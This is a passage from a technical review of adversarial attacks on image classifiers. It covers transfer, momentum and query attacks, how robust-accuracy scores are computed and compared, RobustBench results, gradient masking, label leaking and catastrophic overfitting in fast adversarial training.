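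The ImageNet experiment used four networks: two copies of Inception v3, a version of it that used ELU instead of ReLU as its activation function, and Inception v4. The budget was 16/255, and the iterative attacks took 20 steps. For each pair of networks, Kurakin and colleagues attacked 1,000 images on the surrogate and tested them on the target. They counted only images that the surrogate labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The target also mislabelled 47% to 59% of these for FGSM and 30% to 46% for I-FGSM. The share was only 9% to 15% for an iterative attack aimed at the class that the surrogate ranked least likely, although that attack almost always succeeded on the surrogate. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods may overfit to the surrogate's weights, but did not test this.

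Part of the disagreement comes from how they calculated the transfer rate, which counts only images that fooled the surrogate. FGSM fools the surrogate on fewer images than I-FGSM does, presumably the easier ones, which are more likely to fool the target as well. I-FGSM also fools the surrogate on harder images, which lower its transfer rate. They also reported the target's error rate on all attacked images, which corresponds to the usual accuracy under attack. By that measure, FGSM's lead shrinks from 10–21 points to 1–10 points.

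The remaining lead depends on how similar the networks are. Between the two copies of Inception v3, error rates were 52% for FGSM and 50% or 51% for I-FGSM, a difference well within the sampling error for 1,000 images. FGSM led by 3 to 10 points between networks of different designs. (The tie disappears if a prediction counts as correct when the true class is among the network's top five. Then FGSM causes 28% or 29% errors between the copies, compared with 17% or 19% for I-FGSM.)

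The same pattern appears faintly on CIFAR-10. In Mądry and colleagues' table, FGSM does more damage than PGD only when a naturally trained surrogate is used against a PGD-trained target, which is the worst match. It does so in all four such cases, by 0.4 to 1.0 points. PGD is stronger in every other pairing of naturally trained and PGD-trained networks. Further steps seem to fit the perturbation to details of the surrogate, which helps if the target shares them. If it doesn't, FGSM may have an advantage because it moves nearly every pixel value by the full budget, whereas PGD moves many of them less.

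I-FGSM's white-box advantage over FGSM was also smaller on ImageNet. It raised the surrogates' error rates only 4 to 13 points above FGSM's, while PGD's advantage on the natural CIFAR-10 networks was 26 to 29 points. Among the ImageNet surrogates, the ELU version had the smallest white-box gain, and its I-FGSM images also fell furthest behind its FGSM images on other networks.

The number of steps is a less convincing explanation, although 20 steps might overfit more than 7. Mądry and colleagues plotted the loss for five CIFAR-10 images attacked with 100 small steps. On the simple natural network, PGD images made on a copy still reached a higher loss than the network's own FGSM images. More steps do not seem to ruin transfer, at least between copies.

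A larger budget makes transfer much easier, but that doesn't clearly explain the difference either, because it doesn't show why FGSM should benefit more. Kurakin and colleagues found that raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increased the number of images that transferred by over 20% for every method, while the number that fooled the surrogate rose by less than 1%.

On CIFAR, the iterative attack should be stronger when the surrogate closely matches the target model. Running FGSM as well takes very little extra computation and covers the case where the match is poor.

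### Momentum

Momentum iterative FGSM (MI-FGSM) is a variant of I-FGSM designed to transfer better. I-FGSM discards each gradient after using it. MI-FGSM keeps a running total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}.$$

The total starts at zero. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so each iteration's gradient has equal weight when it is added, even if the raw gradients differ greatly in size. The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier total carries over to the next step. With μ = 0 the attack becomes I-FGSM, and with μ = 1, a common choice, earlier gradients keep their full weight.

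If the rescaled gradient entries for one pixel value are +3, +2, −1 and −2 over four steps, I-FGSM moves the value up twice and then down twice, ending where it began. With μ = 1, MI-FGSM has running totals of 3, 5, 4 and 2, so it moves the value up all four times. The usual explanation for why this helps is that directions that persist over many steps are less likely to be peculiar to one point on the surrogate's loss surface.

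Ge and colleagues compared I-FGSM and MI-FGSM on ImageNet, using Inception v3 as the surrogate. Both attacks fooled Inception v3 on every image. I-FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 28.1% of images, and MI-FGSM fooled it on 50.8%.

They also ran MI-FGSM on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 1/255. Adversarial images made on a ResNet-50 fooled eight other networks 63% to 73% of the time. With VGG-16, an older design, as the surrogate, the range was 41% to 58%. Similarity of architecture does not fully explain the difference, because VGG-19 is closely related to VGG-16 but was fooled more often by the ResNet-50 images (65.80%) than by the VGG-16 images (57.56%). Some surrogates work better than others against almost any target, so it makes sense to try several architectures as well as the target's own.

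Ge and colleagues' attack, which seeks flat regions of the loss, raised the ResNet-50 range to 86–91%. Ten steps take 400 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for MI-FGSM, because each step computes two gradients at each of 20 random points near the image and averages the results.

### Access to the training data

The CIFAR-10 transfer results so far assume that the attacker can train a surrogate on the target's training set. Sun and colleagues measured how much this assumption matters, using four ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with an average clean accuracy of 93.74% as targets. The perturbation budget was 0.1, about three times the usual.

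| How the attacker makes the images | Average accuracy of the targets |
|---|---|
| PGD, surrogate trained on the targets' data | 3.11% |
| MI-FGSM, surrogate trained on the targets' data | 3.45% |
| PGD, surrogate trained on a few images | 53.64% |
| MI-FGSM, surrogate trained on a few images | 49.91% |
| PGD on the first layers, surrogate trained on a few images | 27.30% |
| The same, with Sun and colleagues' correction | 22.38% |

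The standard attack leaves accuracy about 50 points higher when the attacker doesn't have the training data. Adding momentum helps the attack by almost 4 points when the surrogate is poor, but makes no real difference when it is good.

Attacking the first layers recovers much of the attack's lost strength. The correction in the last row models the mismatch between surrogate and target as a small disturbance of the images, so the attacker looks for a perturbation that still works under the worst such disturbance.

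On ImageNet at a budget of 0.1, the method of Sun and colleagues leaves 17.37% accuracy, compared with 14.25% for an attacker with all the training data. They emphasise this gap of about 3 points, but on ImageNet at a budget of 0.05 it grows to about 19 points (42.61% and 23.69%). On CIFAR-10 the gap is about 19 points even at 0.1. Having the training data therefore still gives an attacker a large advantage, probably at 8/255 too.

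Data access matters much less if the surrogate has the wrong kind of training. Sun and colleagues also attacked four robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, whose clean accuracy averaged 88.75%. PGD on a surrogate with all the training data reduced it only to 83.55%, while the first-layer attack, with only a few images, reduced it to 71.20%. AutoAttack, with white-box access, reduced it to 0.00%, so the PGD transfer result overstated the true robust accuracy by more than 83 points.

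### Results from 2026

Two 2026 papers by the same team report transfer attacks on small robust networks at 8/255. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues) provides the CIFAR-10 results, and *CARD* (Li and colleagues) provides the CIFAR-100 results. Both papers study distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger robust one, and include a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training as a baseline.

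| Attack on the PGD-trained ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.50% | 57.52% |
| PGD from six natural surrogates | – | 55.99% to 57.03% |
| PGD from a robust wide ResNet | 65.21% | – |
| PGD from a robust VGG-19 | 63.84% | 41.64% |
| PGD from a robust MobileNet-V2 | 63.25% | 38.36% |
| PGD from a robust ResNet-18 | – | 33.69% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 51.53% | 28.50% |
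| White-box AutoAttack | 48.04% | 24.68% |

On CIFAR-100, no naturally trained surrogate lowered the target's accuracy by more than about 1.5 points, even though the attack took 100 steps and some surrogates were much larger than the target. The robust ResNet-18, which shares the target's architecture, lowered it by almost 24 points. On CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy under a transfer attack is 63.25%, which is close to the 64.2% that Mądry and colleagues reported for their wide network in 2017 and about 15 points above the accuracy under AutoAttack.

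Natural surrogates can also mislead when the aim is only to rank defences. *CARD* lists eleven ResNet-18 networks with different kinds of robust training, all attacked with images from a natural ResNet-18. Their ranking by accuracy under this attack is exactly the same as their ranking by clean accuracy, but quite different from their ranking under AutoAttack. For example, the RSLAD method scores 3.3 points higher than PGD training under AutoAttack but 1.1 points lower under the transfer attack, because its clean accuracy is lower.

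Li and colleagues' results with robust surrogates are better evidence that their method improves robustness to transfer attacks than their results with natural surrogates. The images made with robust surrogates lowered accuracy enough to test robustness, and the method gained between 0.44 and 0.68 points against them. Li and colleagues cite consistent gains of 0.59 to 0.82 points against natural surrogates, but the same version of the method also raised clean accuracy by 0.75 points, which is enough to account for those gains.

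Even robust surrogates can reverse the ranking of two targets. Under AutoAttack, the PGD-trained network is about 2 points more accurate than one trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training. The order is the same on images from the robust VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2, but on images from the robust ResNet-18 the TRADES network is 2 points ahead. Perhaps this surrogate was trained more like the PGD-trained target, which would have made its images more harmful to that network. A fair comparison needs a matched surrogate for every target, because a target that has one will look weaker than those that don't.

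### Query attacks

A query attacker needs no surrogate and estimates the gradient from the target's outputs. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker picks a random direction $u$, submits $x + \sigma u$ and $x - \sigma u$ for some small $\sigma$, and computes the loss for both. The difference between the losses, divided by $2\sigma$, estimates how fast the loss rises along $u$. Multiplying $u$ by this slope and averaging over many random directions gives an estimate of the gradient, which the attacker can use in an I-FGSM step. A rough estimate is enough because the attack can work even with many wrong signs, so the attacker doesn't need the 6,144 queries per gradient that testing all 3,072 pixel values one at a time would take. If the target returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image the target already mislabels and move towards the original, using further queries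 to find small changes that keep the label wrong. Ge and colleagues note that query attacks often need hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas a transfer attacker needs none while making the images.

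## Scoring the attack and typical results

An attack run gives two predictions for each test image, one before the attack and one after. Papers summarize these pairs as a single percentage, but they don't all calculate it the same way. The result of FGSM on Mądry and colleagues' naturally trained wide network could be reported as 32.7%, 34.3%, 62.5%, 65.7% or 67.3%.

### Converting one score into another

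Suppose the test set has $N$ images. The network labels $a$ of them correctly both before and after the attack, $b$ only before, $c$ only after, and $d$ neither time.

| Score | Formula | Wide natural network, FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | $(a+b)/N$ | 95.2% |
| Accuracy under attack | $(a+c)/N$ | 32.7% |
| Error rate under attack | $(b+d)/N$ | 67.3% |
| Drop from clean accuracy | $(b-c)/N$ | 62.5 points |
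| Attack success rate | $b/(a+b)$ | 65.7% |
| Accuracy among images correct before the attack | $a/(a+b)$ | 34.3% |

The last two values are estimates, because the published accuracies reveal only that $a+b$ is 9,520 and $a+c$ is 3,270. They assume that errors stay errors, so $c = 0$. The attack then succeeds on 6,250 of 9,520 images, and the conversion is simply

$$\text{success rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

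An attack that pushes images away from their true class rarely corrects a classifier's mistake. At most 480 images could change from wrong to right here, and if all of them did, the success rate would rise to 70.7%.

Skipping images that the network already mislabels does no harm if they still count as errors, as they do in Inkawhich's tutorial. Leaving them out of the denominator as well inflates accuracy under attack, and the difference grows with the clean error rate. Accuracy rises only from 32.7% to 34.3% for this natural network, but from 45.8% to 52.5% for the PGD-trained version under 20 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy is lower, the increase can be about 20 points.

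A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of images it is computed over. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* reports this number for three robust CIFAR-10 networks, which label 8,706, 8,174 and 9,006 of the 10,000 test images correctly before any attack. A 50% success rate on those images would leave accuracies of 43.5%, 40.9% and 45.0%.

### Sampling error

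A test set is a sample of the images that the network might have faced. If a network's accuracy is $p$ on $n$ randomly chosen images, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 50% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is ±1.0 percentage point for 10,000 images, ±2.0 for 2,500 and ±3.1 for 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The interval is narrower near 0% and 100%. At 3.5% accuracy on 10,000 images, for example, it is about ±0.4 points.

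*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, on 1,024 validation images per model. That is enough images to distinguish 20% accuracy from 50%, but not 49% from 50%. For the quarter-size test set in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, the sampling error is about ±2 points when accuracy is near 50%.

The error is slightly smaller when the subset's score is used to estimate the score on the full test set, because the subset is part of that set. The correction multiplies the interval by $\sqrt{1-n/10{,}000}$, which reduces ±2.0 to ±1.7 for 2,500 images and ±3.1 to ±2.9 for 1,000. It applies only if the evaluator drew the subset at random.

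### Comparing two networks on the same images

In *CARD*, Li and colleagues report 53.10% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with their method and 52.65% for the same architecture trained with the method they build on. The difference is 45 images out of 10,000. If each network had been tested on its own random sample of images, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±1.4 points, and a lead of 0.45 points could easily be due to chance.

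But both networks faced attacked versions of the same photographs. Some photographs are easy for both networks and some are hard for both, and these shared successes and failures cancel in the comparison. Only the images on which the networks disagree matter. If the first network alone is right on $u$ images and the second alone on $v$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{u+v-\frac{(u-v)^2}{n}}.$$

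With $u = 225$ and $v = 180$, the lead is 0.45 ± 0.39 points, so it is probably not due to the choice of test images. With $u = 525$ and $v = 480$, it is 0.45 ± 0.62 points, and the networks could be equally good. For a lead of this size, the interval includes zero when $u + v$ exceeds about 530. Li and colleagues' tables contain only the two totals, so readers can't tell which case applies without a file showing whether each network was right or wrong on each image.

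They compare their one-cycle method with two base methods, using two small architectures and three combinations of dataset and larger "teacher" network. Accuracy under AutoAttack rises in all twelve comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.85 points. The comparisons aren't independent, but their consistency is better evidence of an improvement than any single gap. Under 20-step PGD, however, accuracy falls in three of the four CIFAR-10 comparisons with one of the base methods, so a gain of this size can depend on the choice of attack.

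### Training seeds

A score describes only one trained network, however large the test set. A number called the seed determines the random initial weights and the random order of the training images, so a different seed gives a different network with a different score.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) trains CIFAR-10 classifiers with a fast form of adversarial training and reports a mean accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack over four runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. Two other fast methods, NuAT and LIET, score 0.35 and 0.46 points lower. The paper takes their scores from an existing benchmark instead of retraining the models. If each of those scores came from a single run with the same spread, the standard error of each difference would be about 0.22 points. The lead over LIET would then be about two standard errors, and the lead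 over NuAT could easily be due to chance.

Occasionally the random seed determines whether training produces a robust network. Without the safeguard that the paper adds, the same training method fails in half of its runs because of catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to iterative attacks. A researcher who trained once and got a good network would not know that the method was so unreliable, and one who published only the best of several runs would hide this. A confidence interval based on the number of test images would not reveal the problem either.

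### White-box results at 8/255

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks from 2017 are the usual historical reference. The success rates here again assume that errors stay errors.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Success rate of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, natural | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 99.1% |
| Wide, natural | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 96.3% |
| Simple, PGD-trained | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |
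| Wide, PGD-trained | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 47.5% |

FGSM alone would understate the benefit of adversarial training. The wide PGD-trained network is 23.4 points more accurate than the wide naturally trained one under FGSM, and 42.3 points more accurate under PGD. The gap is smaller under FGSM because it misses many of the naturally trained network's errors.

The two PGD-trained networks also rank differently on the two scores. The wide network is 2.1 points more accurate under PGD, but PGD succeeds against a larger share of the clean images that it labels correctly. It labels 790 more clean images correctly than the simple network, and many of these are presumably close to a decision boundary, where an attack can easily change the label. The attack success rate for the simple network excludes these images because it mislabels them even without an attack.

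A program that answers "cat" for every CIFAR-10 image is only 10% accurate, yet its accuracy drop and the attack's success rate are both zero because no perturbation can change its answer. Its accuracy under attack is also 10%, since that measure counts every wrong answer, whatever the cause. The drop and the success rate are useful additions because they show how much of the error the attack caused.

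Recent papers usually add AutoAttack to the two older attacks. The table below combines results from 2026. WRN-34-10 is a residual network with 34 layers, each ten times the standard width. Li and colleagues train it with squeeze training, a form of adversarial training, and then use it as a teacher for smaller networks. A3, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, is a small module that rescales a network's internal signals. Baselines 1 and 2 are ResNet-18 networks with ordinary PGD training. Baseline 1 is from Li and colleagues, and Baseline 2 is from the A3 paper.

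| Network | Dataset | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 teacher | CIFAR-10 | 84.75% | 62.40% | 57.83% | 54.33% |
| WRN-34-10 teacher | CIFAR-100 | 59.40% | 35.92% | 33.71% | 29.19% |
| ResNet-18, baseline 1 | CIFAR-10 | 82.50% | 57.52% | 51.53% | 48.04% |
| ResNet-18, baseline 1 | CIFAR-100 | 57.52% | 32.12% | 28.50% | 24.68% |
| ResNet-18, baseline 2 | CIFAR-10 | 85.04% | 56.96% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
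| ResNet-18, baseline 2 | CIFAR-100 | 59.26% | 29.83% | 25.17% | 21.26% |
| ResNet-18 with A3 | CIFAR-10 | 84.37% | 62.43% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

A3's apparent robustness depends on the attack. It improves on its own baseline by 5.5 points under FGSM, 9.5 under PGD and 3.0 under AutoAttack. This ResNet-18 appears slightly more robust than the much larger WRN-34-10 under PGD, but is 7 points behind it under AutoAttack.

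The two baselines have the same architecture and nominally the same training method. Their accuracy differs by about half a point under FGSM but by 3.8 points under AutoAttack, which is several times the typical improvement from a new method. Their training recipes differ in details such as the schedule, and the weaker baseline has higher clean accuracy, so its recipe may strike a different balance between clean accuracy and robustness. Still, baseline 1, with no added module, is more accurate under AutoAttack than baseline 2 with A3. An improvement over a paper's own baseline therefore shows that the method helps that recipe, but not that the result is better than careful ordinary training can achieve.

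### Why CIFAR-100 scores are lower

AutoAttack succeeds on 35.9% of the images that the WRN-34-10 teacher classifies correctly on CIFAR-10, and on 50.9% of those on CIFAR-100. The teacher still loses about the same amount of accuracy on both datasets, 30.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 30.2 on CIFAR-100, because its accuracy before the attack is lower on CIFAR-100. Comparing only these drops would make it seem equally robust on both.

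The problem is clearer in naturally trained networks. In their paper on teacher-favorable examples, Li and colleagues report that 20-step PGD reduces the accuracy of a naturally trained ResNet-18 from 95.28% to 0.01% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.72% to 0.00% on CIFAR-100. The drop is 17.5 points smaller on CIFAR-100, although the attack leaves almost no accuracy on either dataset.

Several differences between the datasets lower the CIFAR-100 scores. Each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000, so the network learns it less well and has lower clean accuracy. An attacker can also choose among 99 wrong labels instead of 9, and some of them are similar to the right one. Changing a prediction from otter to beaver probably takes a smaller perturbation than changing one from frog to truck, but both count as one error. Scoring the attacked images by superclass, so that an otter labelled as a beaver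 still counts as an aquatic mammal, would show how many of the errors are between similar classes.

The comparison between datasets also depends on chance accuracy, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. A rough correction is to subtract chance from both the clean and the attacked accuracy before dividing the attacked accuracy by the clean. With this correction, the teacher keeps 59% of its above-chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, compared with 64% and 49% without it. The correction reduces the gap between the datasets from about 15 percentage points to about 11.

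It's safer to compare networks within each dataset, because no single conversion makes CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results equivalent. When discussing the two datasets together, it's safer to give both clean and attacked accuracy.

### Where the best networks stand

Bunzel's *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, ranks the networks on RobustBench by their AutoAttack scores. The top network on each dataset uses a method called MeanSparse, and the two scores, 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100, are too high.

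MeanSparse modifies an adversarially trained network by adding an operation that suppresses small variations in its activations. The operation also interferes with the gradients that attacks need. The leaderboard therefore lists a second accuracy figure from an attack adapted to this operation, and ranks networks by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

| Network | Dataset | Clean | AutoAttack | Best attack known |
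|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appears to add 1.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100, but under the best known attacks it slightly lowers both networks' accuracy. The unmodified networks lead both rankings, including RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking.

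The leaderboard lists Mądry and colleagues' network at 44.04% under AutoAttack, and the best CIFAR-10 score has risen by almost 30 points since then. Much of the recent progress has come from larger networks and from millions of synthetic training images made with image generators called diffusion models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that poor synthetic data limits what a larger training set can achieve.

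Some higher scores are not on the leaderboard, whose newest entry dates from 2024 according to Bunzel. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, with clean accuracies of 95.76% and 82.45%. They replaced the usual convolutional network with a transformer, which splits the image into patches and learns how the patches relate to each other. They also trained for far longer. On CIFAR-10, their large transformer reached 72.17% after 2,000 passes through the training data and 74.97% after 10,000, so the architecture accounts for only part of the improvement.

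Wu and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 result as 3.9 points above the previous best of 71.07%. The margin against the current leader is 1.3 points. In 2026, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reported that using a diffusion model's internal representations during training, as well as its images, further improved clean and robust accuracy on both datasets.

### What robustness costs on clean images

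Robust networks make more mistakes on unattacked images than natural networks do. Bunzel argues that comparing robust networks only with each other, as papers do, hides this loss of accuracy, so he compared every network on the leaderboard with natural ones.

| Average difference in clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Against the best natural network | −12.0 points | −29.5 points |
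| Against a natural network of the same or similar architecture | −7.6 points | −17.5 points |
| Same architecture only | −7.9 points | −14.0 points |

The first row overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best natural networks also have better architectures. The last row is the fairest comparison, but it covers only 41 of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 networks. Bunzel also took the natural accuracies from published sources instead of training the networks himself, so some of the difference may come from training recipes.

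The loss of clean accuracy is smaller at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, though not trivial. The leading robust network mislabels 6.32% of clean images, about 13 times as many as the best natural network, which mislabels 0.50%. Which network is the better choice depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose the natural network gets every attacked image wrong, the robust one keeps its leaderboard accuracy under attack, and all errors are equally harmful. The robust network then gives more correct answers overall if attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. On CIFAR-100 the threshold is about 33%.

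Some designs combine a robust network with a normally trained one to lose less clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, third on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 track, has 83.08% clean accuracy, almost 8 points more than the leader, and its accuracy under the best known attack is less than one point below the leader's.

### What a results table must state

*Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Podder and Ghosh, 2024) reports accuracies under FGSM of 12% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on CIFAR-100 for small networks. Its table has no clean accuracies, so a reader can't calculate the drop or the success rate. This omission matters more than usual because Podder and Ghosh trained for only five epochs and describe a single design with ten outputs for both datasets. A network with ten outputs can't exceed 10% on CIFAR-100. They presumably changed the last layer, and a clean accuracy would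 have confirmed it. Their budget of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, so the scores aren't comparable with those above.

A reader needs the following to interpret a table of attack results:

- the dataset, the number of test images and how the evaluator chose them
- clean accuracy on exactly those images
- the name of the score, and whether images that were wrong before the attack are in the denominator
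- the norm and the budget ε, with the pixel scale
- each attack's loss, step size, number of steps, starting point and number of restarts, and the version of the attack library
- the source of the gradients: the target itself or a surrogate, with the surrogate's architecture and training
- accuracy under AutoAttack, with a note if the evaluator used a reduced version, and under an adapted attack if the network contains unusual operations
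- the number of training runs, the spread between them and any runs that failed
- any training data beyond the standard 50,000 images, including synthetic images
- for close comparisons, a file showing which images each network got right

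## Why a classifier can score well without being robust

Mądry and colleagues trained some of their CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM images instead of PGD images. The wide network labels 90.3% of clean test images correctly, and 95.1% after white-box FGSM at 8/255. Its accuracy is 0.0% under seven steps of PGD at the same budget, so its true robust accuracy is zero. Someone who tested this network only with FGSM could have reported a score about 20 points above the best AutoAttack results of 2026.

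The FGSM results alone show that a classifier can score well without being robust. The table gives the network's accuracy on adversarial images generated using the network itself and using six separately trained networks.

| Network used to make the images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, FGSM-trained copy | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Simple, FGSM-trained | 93.6% | 51.7% |
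| Wide, natural | 53.7% | 56.5% |
| Simple, natural | 64.5% | 67.6% |
| Wide, PGD-trained | 72.8% | 71.6% |
| Simple, PGD-trained | 69.1% | 67.4% |

FGSM images generated on the wide natural network reduce the target's accuracy to 53.7%. These images stay within the same budget, so the white-box figure overstates true robust accuracy by at least 41 points. The target's own gradients are less useful for finding images it misclassifies than another network's gradients. Researchers call this gradient masking, which means that perturbations that cause errors exist within the budget, but the network's gradients give the attack a wrong direction or no useful direction.

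The other warning sign is that accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images. FGSM must have corrected at least 480 of the network's 970 mistakes. Adding a small random step before FGSM barely changes the result, with accuracy at 95.0%.

### Label leaking

A classifier can correctly label an attacked image that it got wrong before the attack if the perturbation reveals the true label. For a two-class linear model, the FGSM perturbation is $-\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the true label and $w$ is the weight vector. FGSM therefore adds the same pattern to every image in one class and the negative of that pattern to every image in the other. A classifier trained on such images can learn to use the pattern instead of the original image content.

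A classifier can easily detect the pattern, although people can't see it. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by the pattern's sign at that position and adds up the results. At 8/255, the perturbation adds +96 or −96 to the sum, depending on the class. If the image's own values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the sum would vary randomly by only about 14. Values in real photographs are not independent, but the perturbation's contribution still adds up over all 3,072 values.

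A deep network's gradient differs from image to image, so the trace is less regular, but the transfer results suggest that some of it remains. FGSM images from the two FGSM-trained surrogates raise the accuracy of the FGSM-trained target above its clean level, to 92.2% and 93.6%. The same images lower the wide natural network's accuracy from 95.2% to 75.8% and 78.7%. They seem to contain something that FGSM-trained networks, unlike natural networks, have learned to use.

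Kurakin and colleagues discovered this effect on ImageNet and named it label leaking. Their FGSM-trained network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 86.2% to 88.7% of images attacked with FGSM at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies the image correctly after an attack that uses the true label, but wrongly after one that doesn't. They then tested Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network and found that it leaked 79 of 10,000 labels at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because other errors outnumbered these.

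Their remedy is an attack that doesn't use the true label. When they both trained and tested with the version that targets the least likely class, the leak disappeared, and accuracy under the one-step attack was 72.0% to 73.4%, below the clean accuracy of 77.3%.

Gradient masking can raise a classifier's accuracy under a one-step attack without making it robust. One network kept 73.9% accuracy under the one-step attack at 16/255 but only 1.5% under the iterative version, compared with 0.7% for a naturally trained network.

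Using the predicted label instead of the true one would also have done little to show that Mądry and colleagues' network isn't robust. It changes the attack only on the 9.7% of test images that the network already mislabels, so accuracy under attack would still be at least 85.4%. Withholding the true label keeps the perturbation from revealing it to the network, but the attack still follows the same misleading gradient.

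### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, gave the name "catastrophic overfitting" to a sudden loss of robustness during one-step adversarial training. It develops as follows:

1. Early in training, the loss rises fairly steadily along the FGSM step. The FGSM image is then close to the worst one in the budget, and training on it improves robustness to nearby perturbations too.
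2. Training measures the loss only at the end of the step. The weights can lower it there by flattening the whole path, or by bending the loss surface so that the loss rises and then falls again before the end.
3. Once the surface bends for many images, the FGSM images become easy to classify. The network is in effect training on harmless images, so its clean accuracy improves.
4. Points nearer the original image now cause errors, but training never visits them. The network rarely recovers by itself.

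*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) describes this sequence in a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at 8/255. Before the network collapsed at epoch 13, a full FGSM step lowered accuracy more than a shorter step in the same direction. After the collapse, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step, which changes each pixel value by roughly 1.6 levels, and rose again with larger perturbations.

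They also resumed training from epoch 12 and tested the network after each batch, with 196 batches to an epoch. The network stayed robust for about 140 batches. Over the next 250, accuracy under PGD fell to zero, while accuracy under FGSM steps of every length rose. The shorter steps became harmful only after that. Testing several FGSM step lengths takes only a few extra forward passes, but it would not have revealed the collapse during those 250 batches.

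The epoch at which robustness collapses varies with the training recipe. In *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020), a CIFAR-10 network was most robust at epoch 15, and its robustness began to collapse around epoch 23.

Wong and colleagues showed that a small change to the training attack can prevent the collapse. They measured accuracy at 8/255 with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts.

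| Starting point of the training attack | Step size | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Original image, training stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random point in the budget | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point in the budget | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point in the budget | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The proposed explanation is that the training perturbations lack diversity. Plain FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full ε, so the network learns to resist only those changes. A random start allows smaller changes, but a step of 16/255 removes that benefit by pushing every change back to the full ε.

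Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed instead that a random start helps because it makes the average perturbation smaller. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found some support for this, since plain FGSM training at a budget of 8/255 did not collapse if the step was 5/255 or less. But they also raised accuracy under PGD from 43.57% to 47.56% by keeping the random start and leaving out the clipping. If the starting point and the step direction are independent, the perturbation's Euclidean length is about 82% of plain FGSM's with clipping and 115% without. Training at 8/255 did not collapse even with these longer, unclipped perturbations, so size can't be the whole explanation.

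Training still collapsed with random starts, at budgets above 8/255 with clipping and above 11/255 without it. Some images may contribute more to the collapse than others. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided the CIFAR-10 training images by the size of their gradients and trained on each group separately. As the step size grew, training collapsed first on the groups with large gradients.

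### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

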